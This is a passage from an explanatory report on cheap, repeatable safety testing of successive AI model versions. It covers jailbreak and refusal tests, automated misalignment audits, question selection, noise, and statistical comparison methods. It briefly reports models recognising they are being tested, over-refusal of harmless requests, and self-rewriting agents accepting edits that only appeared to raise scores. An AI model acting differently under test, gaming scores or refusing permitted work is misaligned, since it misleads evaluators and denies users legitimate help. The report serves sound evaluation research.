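Evaluators test whether a model can act on what it knows by giving it a sealed computer environment, a goal and a limit on time or steps. The usual cyber version is a capture-the-flag exercise. The model has to exploit a security flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, and a script checks whether it found the right one. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Google DeepMind used three sets of these exercises for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at roughly undergraduate, graduate and professional level. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 private challenges and on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The network tests are closer to a full assessment.

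Tool tasks cost more because the model works through many steps and rereads its earlier work at each one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiles the costs of 242 runs on public benchmarks. The median run cost $22 for 50 customer service tasks and $163 for 50 software repair tasks. A single repair task cost between 8 cents and $32, depending on the model and its scaffold. Running one system on seven benchmarks cost about $800.

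*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on some benchmarks, changing only the scaffold substantially changes which models look best. It can also change which tasks a system solves while leaving the overall score about the same. A provider comparing two versions of a model should therefore keep the scaffold fixed. If the scaffold has changed, the provider can run the old weights with both the old and new scaffolds.

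### Refusal and jailbreak tests

A refusal test measures a model's safeguards rather than its skill. Evaluators send requests that the model should refuse, often using a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around its training. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI describes inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its tests of disallowed content. Automated graders then check each reply against the relevant policy. GPT-5.2's faster "instant" version did worse than its GPT-5.1 counterpart, but OpenAI investigated and found that some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes.

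Because the requests stay the same, the test can be used to compare successive updates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a fixed set covers only known attacks, and a developer that trains against them can raise the score without making the model much harder to jailbreak.

A model can also get a perfect score on a refusal test by refusing everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A refusal test therefore needs to include harmless requests, or a rise in the score may only mean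 that the model has become less useful.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, an auditor model receives a short description of a situation, such as an office assistant finding evidence of fraud. The auditor plays the user, invents any tool replies, and steers the conversation towards a point where the tested model might misbehave. A judge model then rates the transcript for behaviours such as deception, sabotage and flattery. People write the scenarios and read a sample of the transcripts, but the conversations run without staff.

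Anthropic uses this method to compare successive models. According to its system cards, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, while Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour (both were released in 2026). A light test should pick up small changes like this. But evaluators have to keep the auditor, judge and scenarios the same, or they can't tell whether the tested model changed or the auditor got better at provoking it.

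Audits are the main quick test for loss of control, because they measure what a model tends to do when someone gives it an opportunity. They cover only situations that the scenario writers and the auditor thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem discussed later.

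### The logic of a screening test

A screening test makes a task easier than it would be in real life. If a model clearly fails the easy version, it's unlikely to manage the real thing. If it succeeds, it might still fail in harder conditions, so evaluators have to test further.

Failing the easy test is stronger evidence that a model is harmless than passing it is that a model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new version is dangerous. A dangerous version would pass the test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the new version fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 21%. Most models that pass are harmless, but the test lets evaluators quickly set aside most of the harmless ones and keep nearly all the dangerous ones for a closer look.

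This works only if any dangerous model would have to be able to do the easy task. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the best, asks for tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous ability and that the model cannot do even after serious effort to help it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that experts can pick the wrong prerequisite. For example, a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats might still help someone use an existing one. The 98% in the calculation would then be far too high, and the model's failure on the test would be falsely reassuring. The same happens if the model failed because of poor prompting or a refusal.

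Evaluators should also decide what counts as failing before they run the test. Reed and colleagues examined three 2025 model reports and found that none stated concretely what result would have overturned the developer's conclusions about capability.

### Four marks of a suitable test

Mougan and colleagues wrote their proportionality test to help regulators decide what to demand, but a provider can use the same steps to choose its own tests. The first step is to check suitability, meaning whether a test provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria.

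- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information, noisy inputs and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in the model's performance.
- **Specific:** it measures something that matters for the risk in question, such as a step in a known route to an attack.
- **Rigorous:** it follows measurement science, so its results are valid and repeatable.

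How much of each of these a test needs depends on the case. A light test usually gives up some realism, which does little harm in a screen as long as it makes the test easier. Sensitivity is harder to give up, because a light-touch evaluation is meant to detect change. A general science exam might be very sensitive but still a poor choice for cyber risk, because a higher score could come entirely from better chemistry answers.

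The second step, necessity, rules out a test if a less burdensome one is at least as effective. Burden includes the money, computing and staff time needed to build and run the test, as well as its intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or disruption to its users. Effectiveness is harder to compare, because one test may be more realistic and another more precise. Mougan and colleagues conclude that no single number can rank such tests.

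Several tests usually remain after this step, and the more informative ones are more burdensome. In the balancing step, evaluators choose among them based on how risky the model already looks, how confident they are in that estimate, and what resources the provider has. If a model is far below any danger level, the provider can reasonably stop at the least burdensome test. When evaluators have little evidence about a model, they can use its training data, development methods and planned scale of release as a first guide.

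### The cyber example

Mougan and colleagues apply these steps to the case of an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three test suites, all of which let the model work through a task over repeated attempts in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the quick screen. It adds flaws to real code and shows the model the segments that contain them. Much of the difficulty of a real attack is finding the flaw in a large amount of sound code, so a model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind. The suite is self-contained and needs only a simple loop, so it is easy to set up and run.

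BountyBench is a middle option. It resembles the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Its range of tasks makes it more sensitive, since few models will pass or fail all of them, and helps evaluators see where an attempt failed. But it requires engineering work, because evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems.

CyberGym is the most expensive of the three suites. It tests realistic discovery and exploitation from start to finish on a larger and more varied collection of flaws, and the larger number of tasks makes its results statistically more reliable. Each suite can reach some level of effectiveness that the other two cannot reach as cheaply, so all three pass the necessity step. A regulator might then ask for HonestCyberEval by default, and for BountyBench or CyberGym if other signs point to higher risk.

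A quick screen that points the model to a flaw has probably lost most of its value for the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step guidance. Such a model will almost certainly pass the screen, and so will its successors. The screen is still useful for a provider's smaller models. For the largest ones, a quick cyber test can be more useful if it checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, or if its tasks are hard enough that the current version still fails some.

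Large developers also find the heavier suites less of a burden than the ranking might imply. Anthropic, for example, listed CyberGym among its general cyber tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. And a provider can make a suite quicker to run by using, say, 30 of its tasks instead of all of them, if it can work out which 30.

### Picking the most informative questions

Item response theory is a method from educational testing for working out how much each question reveals about the person, or model, that answers it. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

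P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from this point. When it is high, models with ability slightly below the question's difficulty nearly always fail, and those slightly above it nearly always pass. Even strong models sometimes fail a question with low discrimination, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous. Researchers estimate all three together from the answers of many earlier models.

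The amount a question reveals about ability, called its Fisher information, is

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. The best questions are therefore close to the model's level and discriminate well, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates. The table shows this calculation for five invented questions, first for a model with an ability of 1 and then for a much stronger model with an ability of 3.

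| Question | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | P if θ = 1 | Information if θ = 1 | P if θ = 3 | Information if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −2.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 99% | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.16 | 83% | 0.09 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.96 | 97% | 0.10 |
| D | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2% | 0.07 | 50% | 1.00 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.5 | 68% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.05 |

For the weaker model, an evaluator with time for only two questions should pick C and E. Together they provide 84% of the information in the whole set (1.45 of 1.73 units) with 40% of the questions. Question B's difficulty matches the model's ability exactly, but the question adds little information because its discrimination is low.

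Adding up information like this assumes that only ability links a model's answers to different questions. Real questions overlap in other ways, so if three of them test the same laboratory technique, the second and third add less information than the formula implies. *Enough is enough* corrects for this with a factor that reduces the information from each added question.

### How short a test can be

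Work on shortening language model benchmarks this way grew quickly after *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that 100 chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with about 14,000 questions. Developers can run a test of that size on every snapshot.

In 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated a safe reply as a correct answer and had a computer choose each question based on the model's previous answers. About ten questions were enough to estimate the score on several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The error was 18% to 34% lower than with ten randomly chosen questions. This advantage shrank as the test grew, and at 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

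Careful selection therefore matters most when a test is very short, but it risks picking questions that only look good by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups and picked the 25 questions with the best discrimination in one group. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other group. A statistical correction for extreme values raised this to 68%. The problem is likely to be worse for a company with results from only a dozen earlier models.

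*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a method that picks questions that predict the full score and don't duplicate one another, then fits an equation to estimate the full score from the short one. It does not use item response theory. With 5% of the questions and results from 30 earlier models, it gave smaller errors than competing methods. It also handles scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as partial credit. It performed poorly when only a few earlier models were available.

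Benchmarks of tool tasks are harder to shorten because they may have only 50 tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the remaining tasks still ranked systems in nearly the right order. They predicted actual scores much less reliably, particularly for an unfamiliar scaffold. One benchmark had only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range, too few to use.

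For a light-touch evaluation, the ranking is enough to show that a new version is stronger than the last, but not to show whether it has crossed a threshold defined on the full benchmark. A provider can avoid converting short-test scores to full-benchmark scores by running the reference model on the same short test and basing the threshold on its score.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) goes further and uses a model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its scores on others that nobody has run. These predictions can help a developer decide which tests to run first. They are a poor substitute for a safety test, because the usual relationship between scores no longer holds when a model has improved in only one dangerous area.

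### Where shortened tests fail

The invented questions above also show what goes wrong when a model improves a lot. At an ability of 3, questions C and E supply only 0.15 units of information, about a tenth of what they gave before. Question D, which the evaluator had good reason to drop, now supplies 80% of the total.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this on real models by comparing 11 ways of estimating a full score on 19 benchmarks. One experiment split the models at random into those used to build each method and those it had to assess. The other built each method on the weakest half of the models and applied it to the strongest 30%, much as a developer must when a new model beats all its old ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

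| Method | Questions asked | Error on similar models | Error on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Average of a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random sample plus a fitted equation | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response method from tinyBenchmarks | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected with the new model's own answers | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A fitted equation clearly beats a plain average on models similar to those used to fit it. On stronger models, its error is nearly three times as large, and asking 200 questions instead of 50 only reduces the error to 11.1 points. The equation was fitted only to the scores of weaker models. The item response method loses less accuracy on stronger models, but it still loses its advantage.

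The last row, the method Zhang and colleagues recommend, uses old models' results to predict the new model's answers to questions it wasn't given, then corrects those predictions using their errors on the questions the model did answer. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only modestly, and doubling the size of the random sample did better.

A short, carefully chosen test should work after a small round of fine-tuning, because the new version is probably similar to the reference model. A snapshot from a much larger training run may be unlike any model in the data, so the provider would do better with a larger random sample. If questions cost two cents each, as in the $6 example, 200 more add only $4, so heavy shortening is worthwhile mainly for tool tasks and tests that need human graders.

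### Saturation

A test is saturated when models have reached the highest score it can usefully measure. A test so hard that every version scores near zero has the same problem. In both cases, P × (1 − P) is close to zero for nearly every question, and a new version can improve a great deal without its score changing.

A test can saturate well below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. SecureBio had also changed the questions slightly by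 then, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

A saturated danger test can also give an inconclusive result. In a test of running an influence campaign, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

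The usual remedy is to write harder questions or change the format. For tests that every version fails, the Frontier Model Forum suggests breaking the task into component skills or giving partial credit, so that progress is visible before the first full success. A judge model can also compare the outputs of two versions side by side. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judging in pairs predicted results for 16 recent models with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.01 for scoring outputs one at a time and 1.37 for the baseline method.

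Developers often delete questions that every model passes. OpenAI did this with its jailbreak test for GPT-5.2, removing examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This makes sense for ranking models, but light-touch testing also has to detect when a new version does worse than earlier ones. If the new version complies with a request that every earlier version refused, that single failure is a clear warning. A provider could delete most of the easy refusal questions but keep about 20 to detect such failures, and report those results separately from the main score.

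### A sample set for biological weapons

METR's template is a starting point for a set of tests on biological risk. It proposes multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols, on which experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%, and a second protocol test, BioLP-Bench. It leaves the pass marks blank, and each developer sets them below the scores of human experts and reference models. These tests suit a developer well behind the frontier. A provider with stronger models needs harder tests, and might use the following set to compare each new version with a fully assessed reference model.

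| Test | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on recent biology papers | Works on early snapshots and takes minutes |
| 100 random virology troubleshooting questions, with every correct answer required | The harder format separated o3 from o1; a random sample still works if the new version is much stronger |
| 50 laboratory protocol questions with open-ended answers | The model can't guess from a list of options |
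| 10 computational biology tasks with tools, three attempts each | Picks up gains from better tools and persistence that an exam would miss |
| 200 harmful biology requests with known jailbreaks, 100 harmless ones and 20 that every earlier version refused | Separates better safeguards from blanket refusal, and warns of a sudden failure |

The first four tests measure capability, so the provider should run them on a version with as few refusals as possible. It should run the last on the version that users get. It would choose tool tasks that earlier models solved 30% to 70% of the time, and keep the scaffold the same. If each attempt costs $1 to $3, the whole set costs roughly $40 to $100 in computing, most of it for the tool tasks.

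Few triggers call for all five tests. When training compute doubles, the perplexity measure and the virology questions may be enough. The provider should run the tool tasks when the model gets new tools, and the refusal test when a wider group of users gets access. Post-training can change both skill and behaviour, so the provider should follow it with every test except perplexity, which post-training can shift for reasons unrelated to biology. The set has no automated audit because the main worry here is that a person will misuse the model. If the main worry were loss of control, an audit would come first and the virology questions would be dropped.

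## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a reference model answers 40% of the questions in a quick test correctly and the new version answers 45%. The evaluator has to work out whether the new version is more capable or whether the reference model might also have scored 45% on another run. This is harder with light-touch tests than with full assessments, because light-touch tests are short and developers often run them only once.

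### Why the same model can score differently

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they looked at. Even with the temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) set to zero, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points.

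Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from a third to 100%. At normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75% even though the model itself hasn't changed. Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and asking each question several times.

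The choice of questions adds a second kind of noise. A model that knows more about viruses than about bacteria will do better on a test that happens to include more virology. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise, and uses the term prediction noise for the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Repeating a test reduces only prediction noise. An evaluator who runs the same 50 questions a hundred times will get a steady score, but another 50 questions would give a different one.

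When a test involves using tools, the computers that run it can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on the same command-line tasks with six different allocations of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous allocation than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the model could solve tasks in previously impossible ways, such as by installing large software packages. A provider that moves its tests to bigger machines could therefore mistake the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the model.

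The choice of grader can affect scores even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judge models rated 141 replies from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The judges differed mostly on borderline replies, since about 94% were clearly safe. But Messing also cites earlier work in which prompt formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

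Adding more questions does not reduce noise from graders or machines. A judge that is too strict on 100 replies will be just as strict on 10,000, so the error bar will shrink but the score will still be wrong.

### What to hold fixed and what to record

An evaluator can compare two versions of a model even with an imperfect judge and imperfect computers. If the same judge is equally strict with both versions, its strictness largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If the judge prefers the new version's writing style, however, that preference will still affect the difference.

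The table lists what a provider should keep the same and what it should record. Several of the items to record come from STREAM, the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to the three 2025 model reports.

| Part of the test | Keep the same for both versions | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions or tasks, and the answer format | Result on every item, including any that crashed or that staff left out |
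| Model settings | Temperature, reasoning limit, number of attempts | Exact model version, active safeguards, number of runs |
| Prompt and scaffold | Wording, tools, step limits | Full prompt and software version |
| Grader | Judge model and its instructions, or the scoring script | Judge version, and how often it agrees with human graders |
| Computers | Memory, processors, time limits | Guaranteed and maximum resources, crash rate, date and time |

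It is easy to overlook that a score leaves out some test items. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. If the next version runs on all 500, the evaluator should compare it with the earlier models only on those 477 problems.

When a provider can't keep everything the same, for instance because a supplier has withdrawn the old judge model, it can have the new judge mark the reference model's saved answers again.

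A good way to check the whole setup is to compare two samples from the reference model with each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of null test. If the software reports a significant change, the test is at fault. The earlier method the paper builds on also used positive controls, which are cases with a known change that the test should detect.

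### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true average over all similar questions. For questions with a right and a wrong answer it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A score of 40% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 33% to 47%.

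When two versions take different tests, both scores are uncertain and the errors add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

With 3.5 points each, this gives about 4.9 points. But if both versions answer the same questions, their results usually go up and down together, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. With a correlation of r between their results, the standard error becomes

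√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

At a correlation of 0.6, it falls to about 3.1 points. This is a paired comparison, and it requires no extra data if the provider has saved the result on each question. A provider that has kept only the averages can't do the calculation.

Paired comparison works because questions on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the 200 questions come out like this:

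| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 66 | 14 |
| Reference model wrong | 24 | 96 |

The reference model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly (40%) and the new version answers 90 (45%). Their results differ on only 38 questions, with the new version alone correct on 24 and the reference model alone correct on 14. The paired standard error is √(38 − 10²/200)/200, or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −1 to +11 points. An unpaired comparison of the same scores gives −5 to +15. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant, but the paired interval is nearly 40% narrower.

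These formulas assume the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same laboratory protocol, a model that misunderstands the protocol may get all ten wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

The formulas also become unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual intervals tend to be far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model fails all of 50 hacking tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 50 in about 8% of tests (0.95⁵⁰). Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, that still work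 in such cases.

### The smallest change a test can detect

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how large a change it is likely to notice. This depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of noticing a real change of a given size, usually 80%. With these values, the smallest detectable change is

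(1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a reference score of 40%, the results are as follows.

| Items | SE of one score | SE of difference, unpaired | SE of difference, paired (r = 0.6) | Detectable change, unpaired | Detectable change, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 3.1 points | 14 points | 9 points |
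| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points | 1.4 points | 6 points | 4 points |

Using five times as many items makes the test only about 2.2 times as sensitive, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Pairing 200 items gives more than half the improvement that an unpaired test would get by going from 200 items to 1,000.

A correlation of 0.6 is a little optimistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, which raises the detectable change to 9.7 points with 200 items and 4.3 with 1,000.

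Asking each question several times also helps. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain may be larger when comparing versions of the same model, because similar questions are hard for them. For two training runs that started from the same snapshot, Wang found that data noise was only about a sixth as large as prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers to each question would let a test detect effects about a quarter as large. That takes 36 times as much computing, which is affordable for a $6 quiz but rarely for tool tasks. Wang also averaged the results of five consecutive snapshots, which turned a barely significant difference between the two runs (1.7 standard errors) into a clear one (3.5).

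A light test of 200 items will therefore detect a jump from 40% to 50% most of the time, but usually miss a rise to 43%. If a provider's alarm threshold leaves only 6 points of room, as in the earlier example of testing at each doubling of compute, a test that reliably detects only changes of 9 points or more is too small.

### "No significant difference" is weaker than "no worse"

Suppose the new version's true ability is 9 points higher than the reference model's. An unpaired test would find no significant difference more than half the time with 200 items, and about 85% of the time with 50. If a provider treats "no significant difference" as a pass, a smaller test is therefore easier to pass because it is less likely to detect a real change.

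A non-inferiority test avoids this by making the provider show that any change for the worse is small. The method is common in drug trials, where a company may need to show that a new medicine is not much less effective than an old one. On a test of dangerous capability, a higher score is worse, so the evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable rise, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies below it. On a refusal test, where a lower score is worse, the whole interval must lie above the largest acceptable drop.

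Here is how several paired results would come out with a margin of 5 points, again assuming a starting score of 40% and a correlation of 0.6.

| Items | Observed change | 95% interval | Significant rise? | Shown to be no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −6.1 to +6.1 | No | No |
| 200 | +5 | −1 to +11 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0 | −2.7 to +2.7 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | +4 | +1.3 to +6.7 | Yes | No |
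| 5,000 | +2 | +0.8 to +3.2 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 items, the new version could be worse even if both versions get the same score, because the data would still fit a true rise of 6 points. An evaluator with 5,000 items can be confident that the score has risen and also that the rise is too small to matter.

The detectable changes calculated above are also the smallest workable margins. A new version that is truly unchanged has an 80% chance of passing a paired test of 200 items with a margin of about 9 points, or one of 1,000 items with a margin of about 4 points. For the same chance of passing, a 5-point margin needs about 600 items and a 2-point margin nearly 3,800.

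*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how much the choice of release rule matters. In one example, an update lowers quality by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks an update only if it detects harm would release this one 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

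When Zhang and colleagues tried their stricter procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because the tests were too small to show that nothing had got worse. A company that required such proof before every release might never release an update. In light-touch testing, failing to show non-inferiority matters less, because it leads only to more test items or a closer look.

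Staff have to set the margin before anyone sees the result, or they can choose one that the new version meets. The margin should also reflect how much extra risk the provider could accept. Statistics can't determine that amount, and the Code's "negligible margin of error" has no number attached. Staff should compare the new version with the last fully assessed model, since small rises from one update to the next can add up.

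### Repeated testing and false alarms

A provider that tests often has many chances of a false alarm, even if the risk in each comparison is only 5%. Five tests on each of four updates make 20 comparisons. If they are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests that overlap in content tend to give false alarms together, which usually makes this chance somewhat lower.

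The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. But the correction also makes real changes harder to detect. For the paired test with 200 items, the smallest change the test can reliably detect rises from about 9 points to about 12, and the chance of detecting a true 9-point rise falls from roughly 80% to a little over 40%.

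Accepting more missed changes in return for fewer false alarms is often a bad trade for a light-touch evaluation. A false alarm takes some staff time, while a missed change could leave a dangerous capability unexamined. A provider might do better to keep the 5% level, expect about one false alarm in every 20 tests of an unchanged model, and repeat any test that raises an alarm with fresh questions before calling in specialists. If the model hasn't changed and the two tests are independent, both will raise a false alarm only about once in 400 cases.

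Correcting for the number of tests makes a provider more likely to release a harmful update if it blocks updates only when it detects harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly beyond the tolerance in one area and safe in all the others, with 512 items per area. When they tested one area, this rule led to the harmful update's release in 92.7% of trials. When they tested 32 areas and corrected for the number of tests, that rose to 99.7%. Using an exact non-inferiority test instead led to release in 2.6%.

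The non-inferiority test needed no correction for the 32 areas, because the update had to pass in every one of them. An unsafe update can pass overall only if it passes in the area where it is unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A provider does need a correction if it tests many candidate models and releases any that pass. With 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that at least one passed in 97.5% of trials without the correction and in 3.0% with it.

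### A test that allows constant checking

An ordinary significance test isn't valid if evaluators check results as they arrive and stop once they see a significant change, which they are often tempted to do. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so someone who keeps adding items and checking will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical models.

Sequential tests solve this, and one way to build them is as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets only on questions where the two versions disagree. If the new version is no more capable than the old one, it should win at most half of these. The evaluator bets a fixed share of the stake, say 40%, on the new version each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. Two wins raise the stake to 1.96, and a loss then cuts it to about 1.18.

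If the new version isn't better, these bets make no profit on average, however the evaluator decides when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. Nine straight wins would be enough, but the 24 wins and 14 losses in the earlier example bring the stake only to about 2.5, so testing would continue.

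Being able to check the results at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With 38 disagreements, a one-sided test run once at the 5% level needs 25 wins, while the betting test needs 27 if it hasn't already flagged a change. Smaller changes also take many more questions to confirm. If the new version wins 70% of disagreements, a rise of about 8 points here, the test needs about 36 disagreements on average, or 190 questions. If it wins 60%, a rise of about 4 points, the test needs about 150 disagreements, or nearly 800 questions, even with the best bet size.

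With a poorly chosen bet size, the test can miss a real change. At a true win rate of 60%, betting 80% of the stake each time loses heavily in the long run, because a win multiplies the stake by 1.8 while a loss cuts it to a fifth. The stake then has less than a one in five chance of ever reaching 20, even though the new version is better. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) reduces this risk by averaging over many bet sizes.

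Their method sorts updates into improved, worsened or negligibly changed, and uses an AI judge to choose which answers humans should label. This could help with open-ended laboratory questions, which are expensive to mark. In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, it needed between 23 and 159 human labels when the two versions gave different answers to 15% of the prompts. When every answer differed, as often happens with free text, it needed up to 1,535. That maximum was for a true change of 7 points, just above the tolerance, and a fairly inaccurate judge.

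A provider sometimes needs no labels to compare two versions of a model, because if they give different answers to only 1% of questions, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1 percentage point. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, used this fact to clear 56% of harmless updates without any labels. Where labels were necessary, the method typically needed 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. It typically took 964 inputs to flag a harmful update. These experiments used classification tasks and small models, and the guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a judge has to score.

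*PACE* (2026) compares a betting test with other ways of accepting changes to AI agents that rewrite themselves. When the agents kept every edit that seemed to raise the score, 33% to 53% of the accepted edits were not real improvements. The betting test accepted no such edits and found the one real improvement at every setting. A more conventional correction for repeated testing missed that improvement completely at its strictest setting. But the improvement was very large, about 57 points, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the betting test would find a 4-point change.

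All these methods assume that each new question is a random draw from the kind of question the provider cares about. Running the same 200 questions on every snapshot violates this assumption. A provider that wants to test continuously needs a large pool of questions from which to draw new ones at random each time.

### How often published comparisons give uncertainty

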